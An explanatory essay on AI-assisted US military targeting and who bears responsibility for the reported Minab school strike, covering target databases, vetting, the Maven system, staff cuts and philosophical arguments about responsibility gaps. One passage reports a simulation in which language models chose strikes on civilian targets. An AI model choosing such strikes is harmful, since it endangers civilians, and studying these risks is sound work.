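# Human curation in AI-assisted military targeting and responsibility for its failures

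## How people and software share the work of choosing targets

Targeting is how an armed force chooses what to attack, sets priorities and matches a weapon or another response to each target. The United States military now does much of this work with software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI). Programs combine satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, propose sites to strike and suggest weapons. People maintain the records those programs use, screen the results and give the order to fire. *Human curation* means the work people do to select, label, update and screen an automated system's inputs and outputs.

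If the chosen target is wrong and civilians die, it can be hard to establish who was responsible, because many people and several organizations each handled part of the selection. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli attack on Iran, two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US military records still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

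The software that US planners used before that attack is a *decision-support system*, which informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Such systems date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote their rules by hand as decision trees. Developers now train much of the software on data instead (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack a target with no human input at that moment.

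### The path of a fixed site

US doctrine separates deliberate targeting, for sites that planners know about in advance, from dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up during operations. A barracks or naval base normally falls under deliberate targeting. The Joint Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a detailed manual, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the general doctrine, set out the steps. Commands may adapt the steps to their own timelines, so practice can be quicker or looser than these documents describe.

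A satellite might photograph a walled compound beside a harbor. Analysts study the image together with intercepted messages and other reports, and judge that the compound is a naval barracks. Software helps them cope with the volume of material. In 2022 an executive of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its pictures. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Image-recognition programs can count vehicles and label objects of interest, and analysts review the labels.

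The judgment then goes into the *target database*, the official record of sites' functions and locations, which the military uses to develop strike targets. The compound receives an identification number, a function code and coordinates. In the controlled part of the database, only accounts belonging to the "responsible producer", the organization with authority over that subject, can create, change or delete a record. An analyst elsewhere who notices a new wall around the barracks can submit a data change request, which the producer must review before the record changes.

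A command, a military service or an agency can next nominate the compound for development as a target. Specialists called targeteers build an electronic folder that describes the site, its value to the enemy, the civilian objects near it and the sources for this information. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* illustrates the folder's purpose with the example of showing evidence that a building is a weapons cache and not a general store. The manual requires targeteers to check that the database's description is current and accurate. Another reviewer checks the folder against the standards, and a site that passes becomes a candidate target.

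The next step is *target vetting*, in which intelligence staff check whether the information behind a proposed target is accurate. The standard participants are the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps. They examine nine elements, including location, function and sourcing, and each agency votes to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. They vote only on whether the site is what the folder describes, and whether to attack it is considered at a later stage.

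Agencies normally have ten working days to reply, or 48 hours for an expedited request, and the manual recommends about 20 targets a session. A large opening attack is hard to vet on that schedule. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, US staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets within days before the war on Iran. At 20 a session, that would have taken more than 50 sessions.

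Vetting is also optional. In 2016 the Joint Staff allowed commanders to skip it but advised against doing so. Two years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff presented it as a tool for sites with a high risk of misidentification or a possible civilian use, because vetting everything would take attention away from the doubtful cases. That reasoning is sensible, but it depends on someone first suspecting a site, and a record that has gone unchallenged for years gives little reason for suspicion. Under the same doctrine, the agencies' answers do not limit a commander's authority to strike or transfer any of the risk to the agencies.

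After vetting, operations staff and lawyers validate the compound as a target. A legal adviser recommends whether it complies with the law of war and with the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may shoot. A general or an admiral usually decides on behalf of the joint force commander. A valid target goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if there are limits on how or when forces may hit it. Staff separately maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Legal review and the no-strike list both depend on the earlier description of the site. A lawyer whose folder describes the site as a barracks has little reason to object, and the no-strike list protects a school only if someone has entered it.

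Each part of the force then chooses from the target lists what it wants to hit in a given period. A board merges and ranks the choices, and the commander approves the result. Software has made this stage much faster. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that preparing lists of proposed targets took staff hours in past conflicts, but that before the attack on Iran, much of that work took several minutes.

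Planners also use engineering models of blast and accuracy to work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the desired damage, and they estimate the harm to civilians nearby. If that estimate exceeds a threshold for the region, the decision passes to the secretary of defense or the president. Under the doctrine, the decision cannot rest on numbers alone. But the estimate also starts from the database record, so a building listed as a barracks is counted as the target and not as a place where civilians might be.

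After the commander's decision, units receive their orders, plan the mission and launch. The Semafor journalist Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers check the targets once more in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice an anomaly, they can request a closer check using software that compares satellite images over time.

Each command limits how old the intelligence behind its targets may be, and a target that passes the limit should come off the list until staff vet and validate it again. Staff planning for possible wars must recheck target images at least every five years. In a crisis, they must do so as quickly as possible before operations begin. But the manual calls for fresh vetting of a listed target only when someone has observed a significant change in its function. If nobody sees the change, or the person who sees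 it cannot get it into the record, this rule will not lead to a new vetting.

### The database and its late replacement

The database in this account is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the DIA oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of reporting by the Los Angeles Times. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, so an analyst can record a change in one system while targeteers keep reading the old description in another. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

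The DIA plans to replace MIDB with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the move is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, drew attention to long-standing deficiencies. Some targeting experts want software to compare the military's entries with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. That would help with sites with an openly civilian use, but someone with authority over the records would have to work through a new queue of discrepancies.

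### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to military users, at first mainly to deal with drone video that no one had time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main industry partner and built the Maven Smart System ("Maven" below), the platform US forces use to combine intelligence and plan strikes. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formal acquisition program in the Pentagon's budget.

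Much of Maven's value comes from combining data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that analysts once spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Maven puts the data feeds on one map. According to CSIS, the version used by US Central Command, or Centcom, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. On the same screen, a user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles available to strike it, send the order and watch the result. An algorithm ranks the options by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.

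Wood and colleagues object to calling all of this "AI", because different functions fail in different ways. They distinguish systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. Both kinds can make the same mistake to the same degree, but software that nominates targets encourages people to let it decide who may live or die. Maven has functions of both kinds, so a claim that "AI" did or did not cause a bad strike means little unless the speaker names the function.

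Maven's image-recognition models search satellite images and drone video for objects such as vehicles, and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A person confirms or rejects the label. Albergotti reports that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites already on its lists. So the harbor compound could have passed through Maven without an image model analyzing what the building had become.

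Public figures on accuracy are few and dated. According to Military Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. CSIS says the platform has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer error rate. These percentages measure how often software recognizes objects in pictures. No comparable figure is public for how often a database gives the wrong function for a building, which is a different kind of error.

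Language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added to Maven later. They let users ask questions in plain English, search and summarize documents, look for patterns across thousands of image detections, and draft possible courses of action. At the time of the Iran strikes the model was Claude, made by Anthropic, although a dispute over contract terms has since led the Pentagon to seek alternatives. Accounts of Claude's role in choosing targets conflict. Military Times describes it as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti describes a much smaller role, scanning and summarizing documents. Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, mentions document analysis, interactive assistants, and tools that let users build their own functions. That fits the smaller role better, but such tools could also support the larger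 one, and the Pentagon has not published what its staff did with them.

The evidence for speed is stronger. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army unit of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Maven had over 20,000 users by May 2025, and would have reached about 80,000 a year later if Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months. CSIS argues that targeting can be this fast without becoming less rigorous, but its figures cover targets, staff and users, not mistakes.

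### Two places for a human in the loop

People curate both the inputs and the outputs of Maven. Curating the inputs includes labeling the images used to train recognition models, updating the target database and maintaining the no-strike list. Curating the outputs includes screening the detections, adjusting the ranking and approving or rejecting a strike.

A targeting system can work as designed and still fail because its input data was poorly curated. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, quoted by Military Times, blamed the training data, not the algorithm. People may assemble such data years before a strike, in another agency, without knowing what the military will attack. The people who approve the system's outputs work close to the time of the strike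 and under time pressure. They usually see the site as the record describes it, so unless they check a recent image or another source, they confirm only that the plan matches the record, not that the record is correct.

*Human in the loop* properly means that a person must act, usually by approving, before a system's output takes effect. In public argument the phrase has come to cover input curation as well. When Albergotti's sources say that humans were to blame for the Minab strike, they mean the thousands of people who gather intelligence, study satellite photos and build target lists. The retired general David Petraeus meant approval of the output when he said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Both statements can be true of a strike even if nobody compared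 the old record with a new photograph.

Software can also take over some of the input work. Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, a person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times. The person said the checks had already caught some anomalies. They will help only as far as staff investigate what the software flags and keep looking for errors when it flags nothing. The habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking is known as automation bias.

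### Five senses of "responsible"

Disputes over such strikes often depend on one word with several meanings. A similar dispute could arise at a bakery that sells a cake as nut-free. The flour supplier has started adding ground almonds and has sent a notice, but the head baker, whose job includes keeping the ingredient list up to date, does not read it. An apprentice bakes the cake from the list, and a customer falls ill.

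The apprentice is responsible in the sense of having helped *cause* the harm. The head baker is responsible because updating the list was her *task*. She also *deserves blame*, because she could easily have read the notice, while the apprentice had no reason to doubt the list. The company that owns the bakery may be *legally liable* and have to pay the customer even if its directors did nothing wrong. The manager may be *accountable*, which means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, in this case a food inspector with the power to close the shop.

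If the notice had been lost in the mail, the head baker would still have the task but might deserve no blame. The company could still have to pay, and the manager would still face the inspector.

People discussing military targeting switch between these senses without saying so. When the Joint Staff makes the joint force commander "responsible" for validating targets, it assigns a task. A Palantir spokesperson who told the Los Angeles Times that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" was also talking about a task. The spokesperson added that there was no evidence that Palantir's software was at fault in the Minab strike, which is a claim about cause or blame. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Centcom, said in March 2026 that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. That could mean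 that a commander will have to explain the strike, face a penalty for it or deserve the blame, and any one of these can be true without the other two.

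## The Minab school strike and the people who could have stopped it

Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound in Minab, a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. On a Saturday, a school day in Iran, US forces were striking the base next door when two of their Tomahawk missiles hit the two-story school and its grounds. Reporters have since reconstructed how the school stayed on a list of military targets for years. At nearly every step, someone's work gave them a chance to notice that the site was a school.

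Counts of the dead differ. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* says Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. In September the Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists of victims and matched some of the names with details on body bags and caskets, which supports those individual deaths but cannot confirm a total. The state media's figure for children is more than a third higher than those from Amnesty International and the Los Angeles Times, and nobody has publicly explained the difference.

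The evidence about how the school became a target is uneven. Commercial satellite images show what the site looked like and when it changed. Almost all the evidence about decisions inside the US military comes from officials who spoke anonymously, some of whom were involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

Officials have said little on the record. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, told Congress that the school lay on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was at fault. In July, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* for CNN, he said it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike, but he doubted that any report could be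 conclusive. Neither man explained who had approved the site or on what information.

The first detailed accounts appeared within two weeks of the strike. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that Centcom officers had created the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the DIA. The Washington Post (2026) reported the same day that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Later reporting has added a good deal to this explanation but has not overturned it.

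### A record that stayed wrong for years

In 2013 the school building and the base shared a compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times dates the completion of the separating walls to 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. Images from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the school yard, apparently playing, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of a CNN investigation.

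These images are the strongest evidence in the case because they don't depend on any official's word. They show what an imagery analyst could have seen, but not whether anyone responsible for the target database looked. In March, Albergotti described the changes as subtle, which may be fair for a new wall but is harder to accept for a painted school yard with a soccer pitch. A check could also have used Iranian business listings, where Reuters found the school. Cooper's statement to Congress doesn't conflict with this evidence, because the base could have been active while the fenced-off building beside it was a school.

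At least one intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed while studying possible future targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). In 2019 the analyst recorded remarks about it in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. Anonymous people familiar with the matter provided the date and described the unlinked tool. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

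In the published accounts, only this analyst seems to have recognized the essential fact before the strike. It is less clear what the analyst should have done differently. No report says whether the analyst submitted a data change request or believed that remarks in the other tool would reach the database anyway. The second person's job, and what that person did with the news, are also unknown. The analyst may have done everything the task required by entering a remark in the tool provided for remarks. If so, more of the fault lies with the officials who ran the databases and left them unconnected.

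Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years without anyone updating the database, though again only anonymous sources support this. The reports don't identify the reviewers or what they looked at. If the reviewers had a recent image and still left the site listed as a naval facility, they missed an error that was plainly visible. They had no real chance of finding it if they had only an old image or were checking that the record was complete. The DIA might be able to say which it was, but its spokesperson described the agency's analysis in general terms and did not directly address the mislabeled school.

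Reports about the age of the imagery are hard to reconcile. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery that nobody had updated in seven years, and The Free Press Journal adds that it did not show the school. But a picture that was seven years old in February 2026 would date from about early 2019, when the walls had been up for roughly two years and the soccer pitch was visible from space. The figure may be rounded, the image may have been too coarse, or it may have shown a school that nobody recognized. The data on the base beside the school could also predate the fence. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarizes CNN's reporting that this data, like much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, was more than ten years old.

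Given how the job normally works, the targeteers who prepared the site's folder could presumably see how old their picture was, but no report describes what was on their screens. The picture was seven years old, past the Joint Staff's standard five-year limit for rechecking such images.

Analysts did not manage to update every record before the attack. Aydogan reports that they refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites largely unverified. This was a defensible way to ration scarce time, because a missile launcher, unlike a barracks, can move. But the use of a fixed building can change, and this order of work made such changes the least likely to be caught.

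Updating everything would have taken far longer than the planners had. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff set out to refresh several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical information alone took more than a year. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill the jobs. The Decoder also reports his view that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. A shortage of analysts explains why the records were old, but not why a command that knew they were old would put an unverified site on the first day's list.

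### The days before the attack

According to CNN's sources, some people at Centcom knew of warnings in the military's databases that information about some possible targets was years old and needed checking. Three people familiar with the decisions said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the three said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Sofokleous10 reports that a site with such a warning could go onto the strike list only if a senior officer approved it. Straight Arrow News reports that the outdated intelligence came from both MIDB and MARS. A White House official neither confirmed nor denied the account, saying that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

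If CNN's sources are right, at least one senior officer had to make a decision about Minab, or about a batch of sites that included it. That officer would have known that the information was old, but not necessarily that the building was a school. The 2019 analyst had seen that it had become a school but, as far as anyone has reported, had no say over the strike.

It would help to know how many of the opening targets carried a warning. Approving them unchecked looks reckless if there were only a handful. If there were hundreds, the warnings did little to help an officer pick out the dangerous cases, and approval may have become routine, but the officer could still have held back the flagged sites until someone had looked at a new image.

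Target vetting was optional but offered another check. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "unthinkable" for a commander to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but according to The Decoder it is unclear whether the commander started this formal process. The official's remark is evidence of normal practice, but it doesn't establish what happened in this case.

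Planners wanted to paralyze Iran's military before Tehran could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list. Staff then entered the Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, into Maven with other possible targets, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for day one. People involved in the Pentagon inquiry gave this account anonymously to the Los Angeles Times. The reports don't establish which Maven function produced the recommendation. The result is not surprising, because the record showed the site as belonging to a force near the top of the planners' list. The software or its user would have had to check another source to reach a different answer.

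The officials also blame haste. In the final days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming aerial assault, which shortened the time for finalizing targets, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven had already cut much of the list preparation from hours to minutes. If software takes over sorting and formatting, people could spend the time they save checking recent images, but the officials' account suggests that the deadline and the length of the list used up that time.

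Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon general counsel's office from 2022 to 2024, is one of the few people to criticize the haste on the record. The Free Press Journal quotes her as saying, "Haste can lead to errors." She accepts that forces under attack have to act quickly, but sees no such excuse for hitting planned targets in an operation launched by choice. There was a military reason for speed, because an enemy that survives the first hours can disperse and strike back. But that reason is much weaker for a building that had been in the same place for at least a decade than for missile launchers and commanders.

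Some Centcom personnel expected Maven itself to flag stale or inconsistent information, according to officials involved in the inquiry. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir denies that it was responsible for finding such problems, and it added checks for them only after the strike. Users could have known the software's limits if someone had explained them, but the published accounts don't describe the users' training.

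This expectation is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the databases did contain warnings. Perhaps Maven's users never saw the warnings and took their absence as a sign that the record was sound. Or perhaps the warnings were visible and staff assumed that someone more senior had dealt with them. The published evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations. The Free Press Journal reports that investigators reviewed databases, satellite images, targeting records, communications and computer logs, and found that the people involved remained highly confident that the site was a Guard facility. People that confident could have known the record was old and still ignored a warning about its age.

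Human reviewers would normally have rechecked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they could have asked for a software comparison of old and new images of the site. Albergotti's sources said such requests were common practice but did not know whether anyone had made one for Minab. Reviewers needed a reason for suspicion before they would ask, and there was none in the record.

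There may have been one more chance, after the first missile, to prevent the second hit. Yeniçağ reports that the two hits came 40 minutes apart, though accounts of the interval differ. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but no published evidence shows that any of them knew before the second missile hit.

### The missing civilian-harm review

Pentagon specialists in reducing civilian casualties might have approached the site differently. In 2019, after a series of deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law directing the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties. The Biden administration expanded the work after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians because of a misidentification. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the resulting strategy, launched in 2022,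 called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analyzing the risks to them. The specialists also helped compile no-strike lists, which include schools, and suggested smaller or more precise weapons (Michigan Public, 2026).

About 200 people once worked on this mission across the Defense Department. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department cut the staff by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a few posts. The figures come from former personnel and people with direct knowledge of the matter, and several news organizations report the same scale of cuts.

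No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that this was because of a staff shortage and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. The review was not mandatory, though it had become routine in recent years. Hegseth is known to have decided on the staff cuts, but the reports do not name whoever decided to exclude the remaining staff.

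The officials say it is unclear whether a review would have saved the school. It might have, because these specialists begin by asking who lives and works around a target, and the answer doesn't depend on the target record being correct. To map the surroundings of the Minab base, an adviser would probably have looked at recent images of the buildings next to it, one of which was a school with a soccer pitch. But even the full team of ten would have had about 100 first-day targets each. Steady work on the no-strike list in earlier years might have helped more than a hurried look in February. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. That claim covers many strikes, so it can be right even if a review would have missed this one.

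Cooper testified earlier in the year that Centcom was improving its efforts to limit civilian harm, and in October the command held a symposium on the subject at its headquarters, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Neither the testimony nor the symposium addresses the anonymous officials' point about who was left out before the attack.

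### Did people or AI cause the error?

Within days of the strike, people suspected that AI had played a part in it. The military had reportedly used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. On March 12, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Hegseth in a letter whether AI, including Maven, had helped identify the school as a target.

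Six days later Albergotti reported, from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, that humans were to blame. These sources reasoned that the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, from a list that Centcom had compiled over decades. People had built that list, missed the changes in the satellite images, and either missed the public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than the current human-run system.

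Later reporting supports most of this. The school was separate from the base by 2017, the year Project Maven began, and the analyst's note shows that this information was available to people years before the attack. The claim about what AI would have done is more speculative. A program that compared current images with the database, or searched the internet for each address, might well have found the school, but there is no evidence that anyone had set one up for these targets. When staff entered the site into the AI-enabled system they did have, the system recommended it as a target.

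The March account also appeared before the investigators submitted their report. It did not cover the bypassed warnings, the absence of a civilian-harm review or the staff who counted on Maven to catch mistakes. But Albergotti quoted Shanahan's general warning that people might become "overly reliant on machine outputs", and wrote that reviewers might be unable to keep up with the number of targets.

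In September, officials directly involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that overreliance on AI was one of several causes, along with poor information about the site, staff cuts and haste. They were better placed to know than the sources in March, but they were anonymous and limited in what they could share, and outsiders could not check their statements against the report. Their clearest example of overreliance was the expectation that Maven would flag stale data. They did not say that an AI model had misread an image of the school or invented its military function, though a reader who hears that "AI" contributed to the strike could easily assume either. Emphasizing staff who trusted a tool can also distract from the senior officers who, if CNN's sources are right, set aside explicit warnings.

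The two accounts are compatible because they explain different parts of the failure. People left a false description in the database, and other people later relied too heavily on software to catch such errors. Both were human failures, so the September account doesn't clear the people whom Albergotti's sources blamed.

The false record, unlike AI, was essential to the mistake. According to the military experts Albergotti consulted, the site would have come off the target list if someone had corrected the record in 2019. If planners had kept the false record and the deadline but used no AI, they could still have struck the school, because a person reading the same record would have seen the site listed as a naval facility.

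The best argument that AI played a larger part in causing the strike is that, without Maven, Centcom's staff might not have been able to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first day. A shorter list might have left out the Minab site, but it might also have included it, given the priority that planners gave to the Guard's navy. Nobody has published the ranking that would show how close the site was to the bottom of the list.

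*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a view among former officials that combines the two accounts. In this view, the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, which leaves very little time to review each one. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, said that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He argued that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

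Lewis's explanation fits Minab better than blaming either people or machines. The false assumption was years old, and in the rush to prepare the first day's targets, nobody challenged it before a missile was launched. Lewis also points to people who had no part in the strike itself. He said militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, and so they don't get them. For Minab, these people would include whoever wrote the requirements for Maven, although no report has described those requirements.

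A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The computer logs that investigators examined might show who opened the record, which warnings appeared and who approved the site despite them. The investigators submitted their report to Centcom in April, but the Pentagon had not released the findings when O'Connor wrote on November 26, 2026, or by early December.

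## Whether a failure can leave no one responsible

A complete report on the Minab strike could list the mistakes of a dozen people without showing that any of them deserves the blame for the deaths. Philosophers describe two ways this can happen. In a *responsibility gap*, someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility, typically because a machine behaved in a way that nobody could foresee or control. In the *problem of many hands*, so many people each contributed a little to the harm that it is difficult to assign responsibility to any of them.

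### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its operating manual describes and causes harm, we hold the operator responsible, and if it does something else, we hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns where it can drive by storing pictures of terrain and how hard each stretch was to cross. The vehicle drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the error came from experience the vehicle gathered after landing.

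Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow could find no one to charge in the aircraft's case, because its programmers could neither predict nor control the decision, the commander did not make it, and the machine cannot suffer, so it cannot be punished.

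Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. If a machine learns from experience, its makers and users cannot adequately predict or control what it does.
3. No one else meets the conditions for blame, and neither does the machine.
4. So when such a machine does something wrong, there may be no one to blame.

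Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to find new moral and legal rules for them. Sparrow concluded that armed forces should not use autonomous weapons. In his view, a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted. He accepted that wars also produce accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objected to weapons that would typically have this result.

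### Ignorance and earlier choices

The first premise is plausible in simple cases. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a driver whose car loses a wheel. She is blameless if she drove carefully, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. But if she had skipped every inspection for five years, she would be to blame for not knowing that the wheel was loose.

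In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Thompson (2017) applies the same reasoning to large organizations. Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. If an oil company rewards a drilling crew for finishing fast, its managers should expect the crew to neglect safety.

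Devitt (2022) distinguishes two kinds of fault. A reckless person foresees a harm and does nothing to prevent it, while a negligent person never considers a probable harm. She adds that people who were misinformed are not to blame unless they kept themselves from learning the truth. An officer whose staff assured him that a file was current has an excuse, unless he had told them to stop bringing him warnings.

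The requirement of control also needs correcting, because the relevant control may come before the failure. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he could control whether he drank before driving. Some philosophers therefore trace responsibility back to an earlier choice that the person did control. A commander who cannot recall a drone after launch may be responsible because they decided to launch it. But the danger must have been foreseeable when the person made the earlier choice. An official who approved a new database in the 1980s is not to blame for every wrong entry in it 40 years later.

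With these corrections, a person can be blamed only if they knew or should have known of the danger and could have done something about it then or earlier. This makes a gap harder to argue for, because its proponents must now show that nobody could have foreseen the danger, even in general terms.

### The commander who accepts a known risk

Matthias's claim about unpredictable machines is strongest for those that keep learning while in use. Developers cannot read what a trained neural network has learned, but they can test how it behaves. If the network keeps changing in the field, earlier test results may no longer hold, though its users still know that they have deployed a machine that changes.

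A paper from the Dutch research institute HCSS (2025) denies that there is any moral gap. It argues that politicians and commanders are responsible for the unjust harm that follows when they deploy a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Wood (2024) similarly argues that in almost all cases some person is plainly responsible for deploying the weapon and for the consequences.

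Sparrow had anticipated this reply. He agreed that if a weapon is merely unreliable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. He thought the comparison fails once a machine really chooses its own targets. But it is hard to see why that should excuse the officer, since someone who knows that one attack in 50 will hit the wrong truck has accepted that risk, whether the cause is wind or a program's choice.

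Tests can also measure such risks in advance. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three since-superseded language models. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Off-the-shelf models in a simulation may behave differently from military versions in a war. But an officer who had seen these results would have known which model was more dangerous, even without being able to predict a particular strike.

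*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) gives the most detailed version of this reply. Himmelreich says that a person controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if the person gave a certain order and would not occur otherwise. A commander who sends out a drone to find its own targets does not control whether it hits one particular truck, because in a similar situation it might hit another. But the commander does control whether the drone puts anyone at risk. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

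Himmelreich points out that three claims cannot all be true: the commander does not control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for that bombing. People who trace blame to earlier choices give up the strict requirement of control. Himmelreich keeps that requirement and concludes that the commander is responsible for taking the risk but not, strictly speaking, for the particular bombing.

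A large attack makes it even harder to call an error unforeseeable. Suppose a commander approves 1,000 strikes, each with a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a wrongly identified building. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent. The commander cannot know which strike will hit the wrong building, but should expect that at least one may well do so.

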